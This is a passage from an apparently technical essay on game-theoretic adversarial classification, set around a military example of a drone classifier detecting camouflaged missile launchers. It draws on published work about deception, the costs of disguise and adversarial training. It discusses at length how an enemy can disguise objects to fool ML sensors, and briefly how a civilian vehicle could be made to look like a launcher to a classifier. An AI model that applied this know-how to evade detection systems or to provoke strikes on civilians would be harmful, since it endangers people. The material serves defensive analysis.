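Moving second is an advantage in the launcher example, so both sides have a reason to adapt faster. In Zrnic and colleagues' model, only the decision-maker can choose its speed, which suits an online platform facing a crowd of users. An army's opponent can also speed up. If the opponent can lay netting in an afternoon and the fielder needs six months to retrain its classifier, the fielder moves first whether it wants to or not.

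Outside zero-sum games, both sides may prefer the same order of moves. In one of their examples, a decision-maker predicts an outcome from people's features, and people shift those features to get a higher prediction. Suppose there is no noise, the true relationship has strength 1 and people can shift their features by up to 2 units. If the decision-maker moves first, its loss is 0.4 and people raise their predictions by an average of 0.4. If people move first, the loss falls to 0.25 and they raise their predictions by an average of 0.5. They shift their features by only 1 unit, because a larger shift would make the decision-maker give those features less weight. This result depends on a prediction formula with no constant term. With a constant term, the decision-maker could subtract the uniform shift whoever moved first.

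### Can an extra model make things worse?

Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, show that a larger choice of models never hurts a fielder who moves first, since that fielder can still commit to the model it would have used before. A larger choice can hurt a fielder who moves second or at the same time as the enemy.

A variation on the launcher example shows how. Suppose, for this comparison only, that using netting is as bad for the enemy as a 10-percentage-point drop in the miss rate, and using blankets is as bad as a 36-point drop. If the fielder owns only Model B, the enemy's payoffs are 6 for no concealment, 15 − 10 = 5 for netting and 40 − 36 = 4 for blankets. The enemy therefore leaves its launchers in the open, and B misses 6% of them.

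Now give the fielder Model A as well. Against launchers in the open A misses only 2%, so a fielder free to switch will be tempted to use it, and against A netting is well worth the trouble. The results depend on who moves first:

| Order of moves | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Fielder leads | 6% | 6% or slightly less |
| Both choose at once | 6% | 6.9% |
| Enemy leads with one tactic | 6% | 15% |

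In the middle row, the fielder uses A with probability 1/39 and the enemy puts 4/39 of its launchers under netting. In the last row, the enemy chooses netting because it knows that the fielder would respond to open launchers by using A. Not owning A protects the fielder because the enemy then knows that the fielder won't use it.

Handina and Mazumdar prove a general version for games with smooth, convex losses and a single Nash equilibrium. The learner can lower its loss by giving up some of its models if another outcome would be better for it than the equilibrium and no worse for its opponent, and if the opponent's response shifts with the learner's choice. The proof uses the opponent's payoffs to decide which models to give up, and a real fielder may not know those payoffs. The result doesn't apply to zero-sum games, where any outcome that is better for one side is worse for the other.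 In a zero-sum game, an extra model also can't hurt a fielder who moves second, because it can't raise the lowest miss rate available against any tactic.

### When the enemy controls what the sensor sees

The fielder often lacks information too. In *Application and Value of Deception*, Hespanha analyses a small air-strike game in which the striking side chooses which of two sites to attack and the defending side divides three air-defence units between them. The striking side corresponds to the fielder because it relies on a sensor, and the defending side corresponds to the enemy because it decides what the sensor can detect. The striking side's loss is 0 if it meets no units, c₁ if one, c₂ if two and 1 if all three.

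With no sensor, the striking side should pick a site by coin toss. Its expected loss is the larger of 1/2 and (c₁ + c₂)/2. The defenders put all three units at one site if c₁ + c₂ is below 1. Otherwise, they put two at one site and one at the other, choosing at random which site gets two. If c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 0.8, they split the units and the expected loss is 0.65.

Next, Hespanha lets the defenders choose which units to display, and the sensor detects only those. They could display the lone unit and hide the pair, hoping to draw the strike towards the pair. The expected loss doesn't change. The striking side can ignore the sensor and toss its coin as before, so deception doesn't help the defenders. The striking side gains nothing from the sensor either.

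The same reasoning applies to rumours about the launcher fielder's model. A fielder who spreads word of Model A while fielding B gets 15% if the enemy believes it. But an enemy who knows the fielder controls the rumour can ignore it, split its launchers between netting and blankets, and secure 28.5%.

Real sensors sometimes detect camouflaged units and sometimes miss displayed ones. Hespanha calls a sensor trustworthy if it is at least as likely to detect two camouflaged units as one displayed unit. Suppose a sensor detects one displayed unit 40% of the time, two camouflaged units 70% of the time, and three camouflaged units 80% of the time. If it detects defences at only one site, the striking side should avoid that site, and its loss falls from 0.65 to 0.605. The defenders still display one unit and camouflage the other two, although this deception often fails.

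Now suppose the first two probabilities are reversed, so the sensor detects the hidden pair 40% of the time and the displayed single unit 70% of the time, and that it detects a hidden single unit 20% of the time. The defenders hide everything with probability 0.6 and display the single unit with probability 0.4. On average, the sensor then detects the single unit 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40% of the time, as often as it detects the pair. A detection no longer helps identify the weaker site, and the loss returns to 0.65. A sensor that detects real objects much better than chance can therefore still be useless against an opponent who knows its detection rates.

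Deception helps the defenders less if it requires a poor defence. With c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.5, the defenders would rather keep all three units together, but displaying a decoy means splitting them. If the sensor detects three camouflaged units half the time and the other rates stay as they were, it reduces the striking side's loss from 0.5 to about 0.37, even though it is untrustworthy.

### A weapon updated between missions

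Hespanha objects to Stackelberg games as a model of deception because they assume that the leader announces a plan and keeps to it, and that the follower believes it, whereas a human leader's first thought would be to announce the wrong plan. Installing a classifier on a drone is a more reliable commitment than an announcement, because the drone will probably use that model until it lands. If the enemy can identify the model and change its disguise during the flight, the fielder is a Stackelberg leader for that mission. Otherwise, the fielder may update the model before the enemy responds.

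Over many missions, the enemy can learn from the fielder's past choices. A simple way to model this is Shao and colleagues' rule for people who see only past classifiers. The enemy estimates the chance of facing A from those choices, giving each mission γ times the weight of the one after it. Suppose the fielder has used A for a long time and then switches to B for good. With γ = 0.5, the enemy's estimates for the first three missions with B are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. It keeps using netting for two missions, in which B misses 15%, and then changes to blankets, after which B misses 40%. With γ = 0.9, the 15% miss rate lasts for ten missions. Tests during those missions would show a low miss rate more because the enemy learns slowly than because B is reliable.

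A fielder who knew this rule could do better still. If it alternated between A and B, the enemy with γ = 0.5 would soon settle into using blankets against A and netting against B, for an average miss rate of 12.5%. But alternation is easy to spot, and an enemy who noticed it would use netting against A and blankets against B, raising the average miss rate to 45%. If the fielder instead chose at random before each mission, with a 5/13 chance of A, the average would be 28.5% against either enemy, and neither could raise it by studying the record.

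This also means the fielder can commit to odds without announcing them. An enemy who responds to the average of the fielder's past choices will eventually respond to the odds the fielder has been using, as Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) point out in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*. The fielder still has to know which odds to use. In the zero-sum launcher game, it can work them out from its own miss rates. Otherwise it needs the enemy's payoffs, and if it doesn't know them, it has to vary its odds and watch what the enemy does.

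That can take a very long time against an enemy with a long memory, because the fielder must keep each new set of odds until it outweighs the old record. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite a proof that the number of rounds needed to get close to the best commitment can grow exponentially with the number of tactics. Their own method looks only for odds that no small change would improve. The number of rounds then grows much more slowly with the number of tactics, but still exponentially with the precision the fielder demands. An online platform may have millions of rounds, but a fielder gets only one per mission and may replace both models before it has finished.

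## What does deception cost the enemy?

Most of the launcher example has assumed that hiding has no drawbacks for the enemy. Real crews need time to put up netting, a covered vehicle may have to drive slowly, and a launcher under a blanket can't fire. An enemy who weighs these drawbacks may decide to stay in the open, so a classifier's error rate depends partly on drawbacks that the fielder can only estimate.

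Suppose that each percentage point of misses is worth one unit to the enemy and that netting costs 20 units. The fielder has committed to Model B, and the enemy knows it. Subtracting each tactic's cost from its miss rate gives the enemy's payoffs:

- no concealment: 6
- netting: 15 − 20 = −5
- thermal blanket: 40 − c

The blanket costs the enemy c. If c is 35, the blanket's payoff is 5, so the enemy leaves its launchers in the open and B misses 6% of them. If c is 30, the payoff is 10, so the enemy uses blankets and B misses 40% of them.

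The enemy switches at a cost of 34, where its two options are equally good. A fielder who estimates the cost at 35 when it is 33 expects to miss 6% of the launchers but misses 40%. Averaging over the uncertainty doesn't give a useful forecast either. If every cost from 30 to 38 is equally likely, the average miss rate is 23%, but B's actual miss rate will be either 6% or 40%. Even a large error is harmless if the estimate and the true cost are on the same side of 34, since the enemy won't use a blanket that costs 35 or one that costs 350.

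A disguise beats staying in the open only if it costs less than the points it adds to the miss rate. Blankets add 34 points against B, and netting adds 48 against A, so committing to A would lead the enemy to use netting and result in a 50% miss rate. A modest improvement in a model can therefore have a large effect. Suppose blankets cost 30 and the developers cut B's misses under blankets from 40% to 33%. The enemy's payoff from blankets drops from 10 to 3, below the 6 it gets in the open, so it stops using them and the miss rate in the field falls from 40% to 6%.

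### Four ways to price a disguise

So far each disguise has had a fixed cost. Researchers more often let the enemy change measurements by any amount and calculate the cost with a formula. The formula they choose affects what the fielder should expect to see. In the earlier linear model, with a weight of 2 on shape and 1 on heat, a launcher that reads 0.1 on both has a score of 0.3. The enemy wants to lower the score to zero, and equal changes to either reading cost the same.

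| Cost model | Cost of a change | What the enemy does |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over features | Size of each change times its price, added up | Lowers shape by 0.15 and leaves heat alone |
| Squared distance | Squares of the changes, added up | Lowers shape by 0.12 and heat by 0.06 |
| Hard limit | Nothing up to the limit; larger changes are impossible | Makes any permitted change that is large enough |
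| Separable | Net loss of capability between the old state and the new one | Lowers shape by 0.3 and raises heat by 0.3, for free |

If the cost of deception is a sum over features, the enemy puts all its effort into the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves this for people facing a linear classifier. If changing shape cost three times as much as changing heat, the enemy would lower heat by 0.3 and leave shape alone. The fielder should then expect launchers with one well-hidden signature and the others untouched. A sum is a good model for burdens that accumulate separately, such as the crew time needed to fit each cover, but a poor one for lost firepower, because a launcher whose missile is back at the depot loses no further firepower when the crew adds a blanket.

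When cost is measured by squared distance, small changes add very little cost and large ones add a great deal, so the enemy changes every signature a little. Speed can roughly follow this pattern. On a 100 km journey, slowing from 60 to 55 km/h to raise less dust adds about nine minutes, while slowing to 20 km/h adds 200 minutes. The second change is eight times as large but causes 22 times the delay. Netting is different, because a crew that has unpacked the poles for half a net needs little more time for a whole one. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) allows for this with costs such as ln(1 + r), where r is the size of the change and each further step adds less cost than the last.

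A hard limit is a good way to model a readiness order. If a commander insists that every launcher be able to fire within five minutes, crews can't use a cover that takes ten minutes to remove, but they can freely use any cover they can remove in time. Researchers often represent such limits as a graph that links each state to those reachable from it, an idea Shao and colleagues credit to Zhang and Conitzer. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), someone the classifier would reject moves to any reachable state that it accepts, and stays put if there is none. The original launcher example also has a hard limit, since the enemy can freely use netting or blankets but not both at once. Under a hard limit, the fielder can't make evasion too burdensome to be worthwhile, so it can only stop evasion by putting it out of the enemy's reach.

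A distance cost works much like a hard limit when the enemy gains a fixed amount from crossing the threshold and nothing from going further. If evasion is worth 4, the enemy will move up to 2 units whether the cost is the square of the distance or 2 per unit of distance. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that the fielder needs to know only this maximum distance and the relative costs of changing different features.

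### Using the enemy's costs to classify

In the last row of the table, lowering a reading by one unit loses one unit of capability, and raising a reading by one unit restores it. The launcher can run its engine warm, which keeps it ready to move, and spend the readiness saved on hiding its shape. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, introduced this type of cost for cases where each state has a cost of its own, however anyone reached it. They define a separable cost as

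c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

where x is the original state and y the altered one. In the simplest case c₁ and c₂ are the same function g. One of their examples is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home. Moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. For a launcher, g could combine lost speed, readiness and firepower in one number.

Under a separable cost, a classifier is only as hard to evade as the lowest-cost state it passes as harmless. A launcher that would accept a higher cost could always use that state instead, so the fielder can pass every state that costs at least as much without letting through any more launchers. The best classifier therefore needs only a threshold on g. In the linear case, this means setting the weights in proportion to the enemy's costs. Weights of 1.5 on both shape and heat give the same launcher a score of 0.3,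 but the free swap no longer works, and the enemy has to give up 0.2 units of capability however it combines the changes.

For example, suppose evasion is worth 30 to the enemy and there are three kinds of lorry. A launcher can imitate the first kind by driving slowly, at a cost of 10, and the second by folding its missile away, at a cost of 25. To imitate the third, an empty flatbed, it has to leave the missile behind, at a cost of 60. If the classifier passes all three kinds, every launcher evades it at a cost of 10. Flagging the first kind raises that cost to 25 and adds false alarms, but every launcher still gets through. To stop them, the fielder has to raise the cost above 30 by flagging the second kind too, and accept false alarms on both kinds.

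In Hardt and colleagues' game, everyone being classified wants to pass and may adapt, but lorry drivers probably don't know that a classifier exists. The argument for a threshold on cost still holds, because passing more of the high-cost states can only reduce false alarms. The best threshold may change, however, because lorry drivers won't adapt to meet a higher one.

To find the threshold, Hardt and colleagues try each value suggested by the labelled examples, work out who would be willing to reach it, and count the resulting errors. The search is fast even when the true classes are too complicated for ordinary methods to learn efficiently. Brückner and Scheffer's game uses squared distance, which isn't separable, so this shortcut doesn't work there.

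Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general cost functions, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard. Their proof uses only two distances, 1.5 and 2.5, in a game where passing is worth 2. The shorter move is always worthwhile and the longer one never is, so the difficult cases are in effect fixed limits on how the enemy can move. Their method can also handle an enemy who has several separable cost functions and always uses the lowest, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of functions. Computing time is separate from the number of examples needed to learn, and *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) lists positive learning results for both separable costs and graphs of permitted changes.

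Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned rough costs to 15 features. Removing a web address cost a spammer 1 unit because the message then loses its purpose, while adding words cost only 0.1. They then deliberately made these assumed costs wrong by adding random noise and including a squared-distance term that the method ignored. The method still beat a support vector machine once the simulated spammers made even small changes. Because the support vector machine ignores the enemy altogether, this comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the method lost by using the wrong costs.

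### When hiding makes the attack less useful

A launcher can also hide by behaving like ordinary traffic, and then the cost is whatever it could have achieved by behaving differently. Dritsoula and colleagues build this into the attacker's payoff. Each pattern of behaviour v has a reward R(v), which the attacker keeps even if the defender detects it, and detection costs the attacker c_d:

- attacker's payoff = R(v) − c_d if flagged, and R(v) otherwise
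- defender's payoff = −(attacker's payoff) − ((1 − p)/p) × c_fa × (false-alarm rate)

Here p is the probability that the object is an attacker and c_fa is the cost of a false alarm. The factor (1 − p)/p is the number of harmless objects per attacker. Both sides choose at the same time and know all these numbers.

Suppose a drone watches vehicles that either drive through an area or stop at a clearing from which a missile could be fired. One vehicle in five is a launcher, and the rest are lorries, 25% of which stop at the clearing to rest. A launcher receives a reward of 1 for driving through or 3 for stopping, and a penalty of 5 if it is detected. The fielder receives a penalty of 2 for each false alarm.

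There are four lorries for every launcher, and on average one of the four stops. If the fielder flags every vehicle that stops, it loses 2 per launcher to false alarms and gains 5 for each launcher caught. The loss and gain balance when 40% of launchers stop. If more did, the fielder would always flag stopped vehicles, and if fewer did, it would never flag them. At that 40% rate, flagging vehicles that drive through isn't worthwhile, because the fielder would lose 3 × 2 = 6 to false alarms and gain only 5 × 0.6 = 3.

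The launcher must also be indifferent, or it would always choose the same pattern. Driving through gives it 1 for certain. If the fielder flags stopped vehicles with probability π, stopping gives it 3 − 5π. These are equal when

π = (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4.

So 40% of launchers stop, and the fielder flags 40% of those. It catches 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of all launchers and misses 84%. It also flags 10% of the lorries.

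The enemy's payoffs determine the detection probability, π. The fielder's false-alarm cost doesn't affect π, but it determines how often the enemy stops. If a false alarm cost 1.6 instead of 2, the fielder would still flag 40% of stopped vehicles, but only 32% of launchers would stop and the miss rate would rise to 87.2%. A tester who looked only at misses would conclude that the system had got worse, but the fielder's total loss per launcher would fall from 1.8 to 1.64 because more launchers would settle for the less useful pattern.

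Raising the enemy's penalty for detection has a similar effect at first. At a penalty of 7, the fielder misses 92% of launchers because so few of them stop. But in this game the fielder gains whatever the enemy loses from a detection. Above 8, catching one launcher is worth more than four false alarms, so the fielder starts flagging vehicles that drive through as well. At 9 it misses only about 15% of launchers, but it flags 83% of the lorries. The launchers' payoff is then −6. A real enemy would probably keep them at home, but this version of the game doesn't allow that.

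Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any number of behaviours, with the defender drawing its reward threshold at random. With 100 possible behaviours, it has only 101 thresholds to consider, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ possible classifiers. For most thresholds, the probability is the step up in reward at that point divided by the detection cost, as in (3 − 1)/5. Wherever detection is possible but not certain, the attacker imitates normal traffic, using each behaviour with probability

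α(v) = ((1 − p)/p) × (c_fa/c_d) × P_N(v),

where P_N(v) is the share of normal traffic that behaves this way. In the example this is 4 × (2/5) × 0.25 = 0.4.

Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge where the model doesn't apply. It assumes that an attacker keeps its reward after detection, as the publisher of a malicious app might if the app made money before the store removed it. It doesn't fit a spammer, who gets nothing from a message that a filter blocks. Likewise, it fits a launcher that the fielder finds after it has fired, but not one that the fielder destroys beforehand. The detection cost must also be the same for every attack and equal to the defender's gain. Fines for tax fraud don't meet this condition because they depend on the amount. The game is played only once, and the analysis would change considerably with several kinds of attacker.

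Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, call the assumption about rewards "unreasonable in many applications such as bank fraud" and let the payoffs after detection and after escape be unrelated. If a detected launcher loses its reward as well as the 5, stopping gives it 3 − 8π. The fielder then needs to flag only 25% of stopped vehicles, and 25% of launchers stop. The miss rate rises from 84% to almost 94%, even though the detector and the rewards for a launcher that escapes are unchanged.

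In a separate experiment, Dritsoula and colleagues looked at whether a defender should pay for a second source of information. The defender first saw only how often a user accessed a valuable server, then also saw what share of the user's other connections failed. The second measurement raised the defender's payoff, but the attacker removed most of that gain after finding out about the measurement and responding to it.

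### Why more channels are harder to deceive

The value of an extra sensor depends on the resources the enemy needs to deceive it. According to "Jones' Lemma", an intelligence officers' maxim named after the scientist R. V. Jones, deception gets harder as the target gains more channels of information, but within limits the target is more likely to believe the deception if the deceiver controls more of those channels. Fuchs and Khargonekar derive a version of the lemma from a zero-sum game in *Games, Deception, and Jones' Lemma* (2011).

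In their story, a drug dealer hides drugs in either a community centre or a warehouse, and the police raid one of the two. The dealer represents the enemy, and the police represent the fielder. The dealer's losses are as follows.

| Drugs hidden in | Police raid the centre | Police raid the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Community centre | 4 | 3 |
| Warehouse | 1 | 5 |

Without any information, both sides randomise and the dealer's expected loss is 3.4. If the police have n informants who always know where the drugs are and report truthfully, the police raid the right place every time, so the dealer chooses the centre and loses 4. But the dealer can pay each informant an amount c to name the wrong place, and the police know this.

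At equilibrium the dealer uses the centre 80% of the time and bribes nobody. The other 20% of the time it uses the warehouse and pays every informant to name the centre. The police therefore always hear "the centre" and have to decide how far to trust it. They raid the centre with probability (2 + nc)/5, and the dealer's expected loss is

3.4 + nc/5.

The total price of the bribes, nc, determines both numbers. The police can rely more on what they hear when a lie would cost more. If the police would raid the centre anyway, deception saves the dealer 4 − 1 = 3, so the dealer gives it up once nc exceeds 3. Fuchs and Khargonekar call 3/(nc) the "Jones' Ratio", and deception pays only while it is above 1. Their formula gives the following losses for the dealer.

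| Price per informant | 1 informant | 5 informants | 15 informants | 25 informants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 3.44 | 3.60 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.01 | 3.40 | 3.41 | 3.43 | 3.45 |

At a price of 0.2, increasing the number of informants from one to 15 eliminates the benefit of deception, and adding more has no further effect. At 0.01, even 25 perfect informants barely help the police. Fuchs and Khargonekar also computed solutions for unreliable informants. At a price of 2, bribery was worthwhile only against a single informant. At 0.2, the dealer bribed large groups while they were fairly inaccurate and stopped as their accuracy improved.

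Jones' Lemma depends on the enemy having to bribe each informant separately. But a shed hides a launcher from both a camera and a heat sensor, so the enemy may need only one disguise to deceive two sensors. A fielder who applies the lemma should therefore count the disguises the enemy needs rather than the sensors on the drone.

### When the fielder doesn't know the costs

All these results assume that the fielder knows what hiding costs the enemy. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld studied a fielder that doesn't know this and has only one chance to choose a classifier. They proved that for any two different sets of relative costs, some population has a perfect linear classifier under each set, but any classifier that is perfect under one set gets half the cases wrong under the other. They constructed that population as a worst case, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that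 such failures are common.

The paper's second result concerns a more ordinary population, made up of two equally common classes that each follow a bell curve. Everyone wants to be classified as positive and can move some distance towards the positive class. The classifier's threshold allows for this movement, so an error in the estimated distance puts the threshold in the wrong place. If the centre of each class lies two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, the error rate is 2.3% when the estimate is correct. The paper's formula gives an error rate of 8% when the estimate is off by one standard deviation, 25% when it is off by two and 42% when it is off by three.

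A fielder's mistakes about the enemy's costs do the most damage when those costs are low, because the distance the enemy can move is its budget divided by the cost per unit. With a budget of 1, the enemy can move 2 units at a cost of 0.5 per unit and 4 units at a cost of 0.25. At a cost of 10, the same error of 0.25 changes the distance only from 0.1 to about 0.103. A fielder with limited intelligence on the enemy should therefore study its lowest-cost disguises first.

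Assuming that hiding costs less than it does isn't always safe. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld explain that this can fail when honest people adapt too, because a bank may then set its threshold out of good borrowers' reach. The launcher fielder doesn't have that problem, but it may predict too few misses. Lower costs can't reduce the enemy's best payoff, but they can lead it to choose a disguise that the classifier handles better. Suppose blankets cost 30 and netting costs 20, but the fielder cautiously puts netting at 4. It then expects netting to give the enemy a payoff of 15 − 4 = 11 against Model B, just above the 10 from blankets, so it predicts a miss rate of 15%. The enemy actually uses blankets, and B misses 40%.

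Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy is to list all the costs that seem plausible and choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk across the whole list:

min over β of max over c in C of Risk(β, c),

where β is the set of weights and C is the set of plausible costs. For a given β, they show that the costs matter only through the largest change in score that anyone can afford. This makes the worst cost easy to find. The method penalises weights on features that are cheap to change more heavily than weights on expensive ones. They prove that it gets close to the best worst-case result for a smooth substitute for the error count. The set C has to be wide enough to contain the true cost, but a needlessly wide one makes the classifier too cautious.

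The same approach works well in the launcher example if the fielder can randomise. Suppose the fielder knows only that blankets cost between 30 and 38 and netting between 18 and 22. Before each flight it picks Model A with probability 0.2 and Model B otherwise, and the enemy knows these odds. The expected miss rates are 5.2% in the open, 22% under netting and 34% under blankets. Even at the lowest costs, either disguise gives the enemy a payoff of only 4, compared with 5.2 in the open, so it leaves its launchers in the open. The fielder misses 5.2% of them throughout these cost ranges, whereas with Model B alone it would miss either 6% or 40%, depending on the costs. This works only while the ranges are fairly narrow. If netting might cost 10 and blankets 20, no odds would keep every launcher in the open.

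Roussillon and Loiseau instead give each possible kind of attacker a probability, so the defender minimises its average loss rather than its worst-case loss. The best strategy depends on only a few numbers, however many behaviours there are, and the defender can learn them from labelled examples without knowing how normal traffic behaves. But the defender still needs to know the most that each kind of attacker could gain and the lowest gain the defender could hold it to.

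The classifier can also change costs. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of universities that stopped requiring test scores. Demand for test coaching fell, and applicants spent more on help with essays and activities. In the paper's model, a university chooses one classifier this year and another next year. This year's choice determines the range of next year's costs, and the university prepares for the worst cost in that range.

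Alhanouti and colleagues simulated admissions using published figures on test scores and activities. The classifier that allowed for changing manipulation costs made 26.8 errors per 100 applicants in the first year, slightly more than the 25.9 of one that ignored the changes. In the second year it made 7.4 errors, against 23.7, bringing the two-year totals to 34.23 and 49.66. Most of the improvement came from raising the cost of manipulation, and the number of applicants who altered their features in the second year fell from 18.3 to 2.5 per 100. However, the researchers chose how the classifier would affect future costs and used the same assumption in both training and testing, so the size of the gain depends on that choice.

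An army's opponent may respond similarly. If a fielder relies on Model B for years, the enemy has a reason to build a factory for thermal blankets. Once the factory lowers their cost from 35 to 30, the enemy starts using them, and the share of launchers Model B misses rises from 6% to 40%.

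## What does the enemy want, and what if the fielder misjudges it?

An enemy builds a blanket factory only if it wants its launchers to go unseen. We have assumed so far that it does, because the enemy's payoff in the launcher example has always been the share of launchers missed, minus any cost of hiding them. We now keep the six miss rates and change only the enemy's goal.

Suppose the enemy has a stock of worn-out launchers and wants the fielder to waste missiles on them. They are still launchers, so the table still applies, but the enemy now gains each time the model recognises one. The enemy therefore leaves them all in the open, where Model A misses 2% and Model B misses 6%. The fielder's testers would report a low miss rate while the fielder used up its missiles on worn-out launchers.

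An enemy that wants the fielder to strike civilians can alter a bus or an aid lorry until the model labels it a launcher, and then film the wreckage. The table doesn't cover this enemy, because it lists only misses. The example assumes that both models raise false alarms equally often, but that assumption applies only to vehicles nobody has tampered with. Dalvi and colleagues' spam model also leaves this enemy out, because its spammer can't alter innocent messages.

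*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) describes a common way of sorting attackers by goal. An integrity violation makes the classifier give particular objects the label the attacker wants, such as "harmless" for a launcher. An availability violation raises the overall error rate until the system is unusable. An enemy who wants the fielder's crews to stop trusting the classifier and switch it off gains from both missed launchers and false alarms, while an enemy who wants to save its launchers gains nothing from a false alarm.

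### Capabilities or intentions?

A fielder who doesn't know the enemy's goal can prepare for everything the enemy is able to do, or for what it will probably try to do. Military staffs faced this choice long before classifiers existed. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, pointed out that US doctrine told commanders to plan on the enemy's capabilities. According to the CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, commanders take a list of enemy capabilities and consider each possible action of their own against each capability. This is close to filling in a payoff table and choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Haywood called the doctrine conservative and used game theory to work out what a commander risks by planning on an estimate of the enemy's intentions instead.

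A US Army officer took up the idea half a century later. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, applied it to the Tannenberg campaign of 1914, in which German forces faced two Russian armies. Cantwell ranked 24 combinations of plans from 1 (worst for Germany) to 24 (best). After removing plans that were never better than another, these remained:

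| German plan | Russians attack in the north | Russians attack in the south | Russians defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| Defend along the Vistula | 10 | 9 | 18 |

If the Germans plan around what the Russians can do, they should defend along the Vistula, where the worst outcome is 9. A German commander who was sure that the Russians would attack in the south would attack in the north, for an outcome of 15. If that commander was wrong, the outcome would be 3 or 2.

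Cantwell's software recommended a mixed strategy, attacking 7.7% of the time and defending otherwise, with a value of 9.46. I wouldn't rely on those figures, because the entries are only ranks. Averaging them requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, which nobody established, while comparing worst cases requires only their order. Haywood also thought mixed strategies were harder to use than the rest of the theory, though possibly helpful to small units. Unlike a general fighting a single battle such as Tannenberg, a drone unit that flies every day can at least choose its model at random many times.

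Cantwell argues for planning on capabilities because whatever the enemy intends must be among the things it can do, so a plan that covers everything it can do also covers what it intends. Cantwell takes the cautionary example of Pearl Harbor from Haywood. American planners there had not prepared for something Japan was able to do. The argument for planning on intentions is that commanders seldom have enough forces to cover every enemy option and still concentrate them anywhere. A correct guess about intentions also gives a better outcome than the worst-case plan.

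Such a guess may rest on good evidence. Bainbridge (2016) recounts in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* that in early 1943 radio intercepts gave the Americans the starting point, destination and date of a Japanese invasion fleet. But it is hard to judge afterwards how much a commander was guessing. Ravid (1990) reports in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* that facts revealed long after Haywood's article add to what was known about its historical case and affect the core of its argument.

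Planners also tend to assume that the enemy thinks as they do. Cantwell recounts how Allied air planners left the German electrical grid alone because they supposed it had as much spare capacity as the American one, when it had far less. The same habit can mislead a fielder about the enemy's goals. Cantwell concedes that opponents may not agree on who won, as after the 1991 Gulf War, but thinks this matters less at the tactical level, where one side's loss directly benefits the other. That view is reasonable for a hidden launcher but less convincing for a bus that the fielder destroys by mistake, because the harm to the fielder is political.

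### Training for one kind of opponent

Developers of image classifiers make the same choice when they train against attack. The standard defence, adversarial training, is a form of planning on capabilities because it prepares for any error that an attacker can cause by changing pixels within a fixed limit. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue in *Adversaries with Incentives* that this is needlessly cautious against an opponent with goals of its own.

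Their opponent receives a payoff u(y, y′) when the classifier gives an object of class y the label y′. It chooses the alteration δᵤ, within the pixel limit, that brings it the highest payoff. The fielder lists the payoffs it considers plausible, in a set U, and looks for the classifier f that solves

min over f of max over u in U of E[ ℓ(y, f(x + δᵤ)) ],

where ℓ again counts errors. If U contains every possible payoff function, this is the same as adversarial training. If U contains only an opponent who wants nothing, it is ordinary training. Everything in between is a bet on the enemy's intentions, and the fielder can make the bet as narrow as it likes.

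Ehrenberg and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network against opponents who differed only in their goals. They used CIFAR-10, whose photographs fall into ten classes of animals and vehicles, so each picture has nine possible wrong labels.

| Wrong labels that are useful to the opponent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 79.8% |
| One per class | 69.9% on average |
| Three per class | 58.5% on average |
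| All nine | 45.5% |

Every attacker in the table could change the pixels by the same amount, so the 54.5% error rate measured against the last one would badly overstate the errors that an opponent with fewer useful labels could cause. It also matters which labels are useful. Accuracy against opponents with a single useful label ranged from 59.8% to 77.3%, and it was generally lower when the opponent wanted an image mistaken for a similar class, such as a dog for a cat, than for a dissimilar one, such as a dog for a truck.

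Guarding against attack also lowered the network's accuracy when nobody attacked. An ordinary network of the same design scored 93.1% in that case, 13.3 points higher, but its accuracy fell to zero under attack.

Ehrenberg and colleagues then trained a network specifically for opponents who want drastic changes, from animal to vehicle or the reverse.

| Tested against | Adversarial training | Training for drastic changes |
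|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.8% | 85.1% |
| Opponents who want drastic changes | 67.4% | 73.4% |
| An opponent who gains from any error | 45.5% | 33.4% |

With the specialised network, the fielder gains 6 points if it has judged the enemy correctly and loses 12.1 if the enemy in fact gains from any error. If the fielder counts all errors as equally bad, the specialised network is the better choice only when the fielder is more than 67% sure (12.1 out of 18.1) that it faces the enemy it expected and not one that gains from any error.

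A fielder looking for launchers should probably expect less than this. An enemy who disguises a launcher as a lorry, or a bus as a launcher, wants the classifier to mistake one class for a similar one. When Ehrenberg and colleagues trained for opponents who want a similar class, accuracy against them rose by only 2.9 points, from 49.6% to 52.5%, and accuracy against the unrestricted opponent fell from 45.5% to 40.7%.

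They also tried hedging by training the network mostly against the expected opponent and sometimes against a random one with a different target. More hedging reduced the harm from a wrong guess. But even when the training opponents were entirely random, the network did worse against its worst single-target opponent than the adversarially trained network did.

### Giving each goal a probability

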